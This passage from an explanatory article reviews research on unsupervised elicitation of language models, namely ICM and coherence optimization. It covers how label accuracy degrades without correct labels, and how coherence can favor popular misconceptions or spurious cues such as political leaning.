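Later work found simpler methods and serious problems. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, ran the official ICM code on the helpfulness task. The accuracy of its labels rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the code had labelled all 256 examples. On the blog task, accuracy peaked at about 65% and fell to about 60%, and on either task someone without the correct labels could not have known when to stop.

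They also found that much of the gain was possible without ICM. Feeding a model's predictions back to it as examples and removing contradictions closed 83–100% of the gap between using no examples and using many correctly labelled ones. But when they increased the training data from about 2,000 to about 30,000 items, correct labels improved accuracy by about ten percentage points, while most of the unsupervised methods gained nothing or collapsed. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that training on a small set mostly draws out abilities the model already has, while training on a large one adds new abilities.

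The result on common misconceptions also benefited somewhat from the correct labels. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, the rule for detecting contradictions used these labels to decide which answers had to share a label. If the model recognized one answer as obviously false, the rule could determine the labels of the others.

### Coherence and truth

The argument for coherence is that one simple rule explains a correct set of labels, while each random mistake needs a separate explanation. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) formalizes this by treating coherence as the joint probability that a pretrained model assigns to its answers, so the most coherent answers also have the shortest description under that model. The paper proves that self-improvement succeeds when the pretrained model approximates the process that generated the data well.

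This condition is also the weak point of the argument, because incorrect labels can be just as coherent as correct ones. If all four labels in the arithmetic example are reversed, they still don't contradict each other, and they follow an equally simple rule in which "true" means "wrong". ICM has to rely on the model already associating "true" with correct statements, much as Dawid and Skene's method has to assume that raters do better than chance.

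Popular misconceptions are a harder case, because a model has read a lot of text that repeats them. Suppose the popular answers differ from the correct ones on ten questions out of 100. If the model predicts each of the ten popular answers with probability 0.9 and each correct one with probability 0.8, and the other 90 questions contribute equally to both scores, the popular answers score higher by 10 × ln(0.9/0.8), or about 1.2, and ICM would favor them even though they are wrong.

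Experiments show that models do settle on the wrong rule. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, gave models pairs of maths solutions and added a note that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. When the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their factual accuracy. The methods were also about as confident about political value judgments, which have no correct answer, as about maths. The team tested a method that is based on similar ideas to ICM and needs less compute, but did not run ICM itself.

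They also tried adding correct labels from an easier task to steer the model towards the truth, which helped in some cases but not reliably. The example with 100 questions suggests one reason. If the correct and popular answers agree on all the easy questions, training on those labels can't teach the model to prefer the correct answer over the popular one. Only the ten disputed questions distinguish the two, and a rater who shares the misconception will label them wrongly too.
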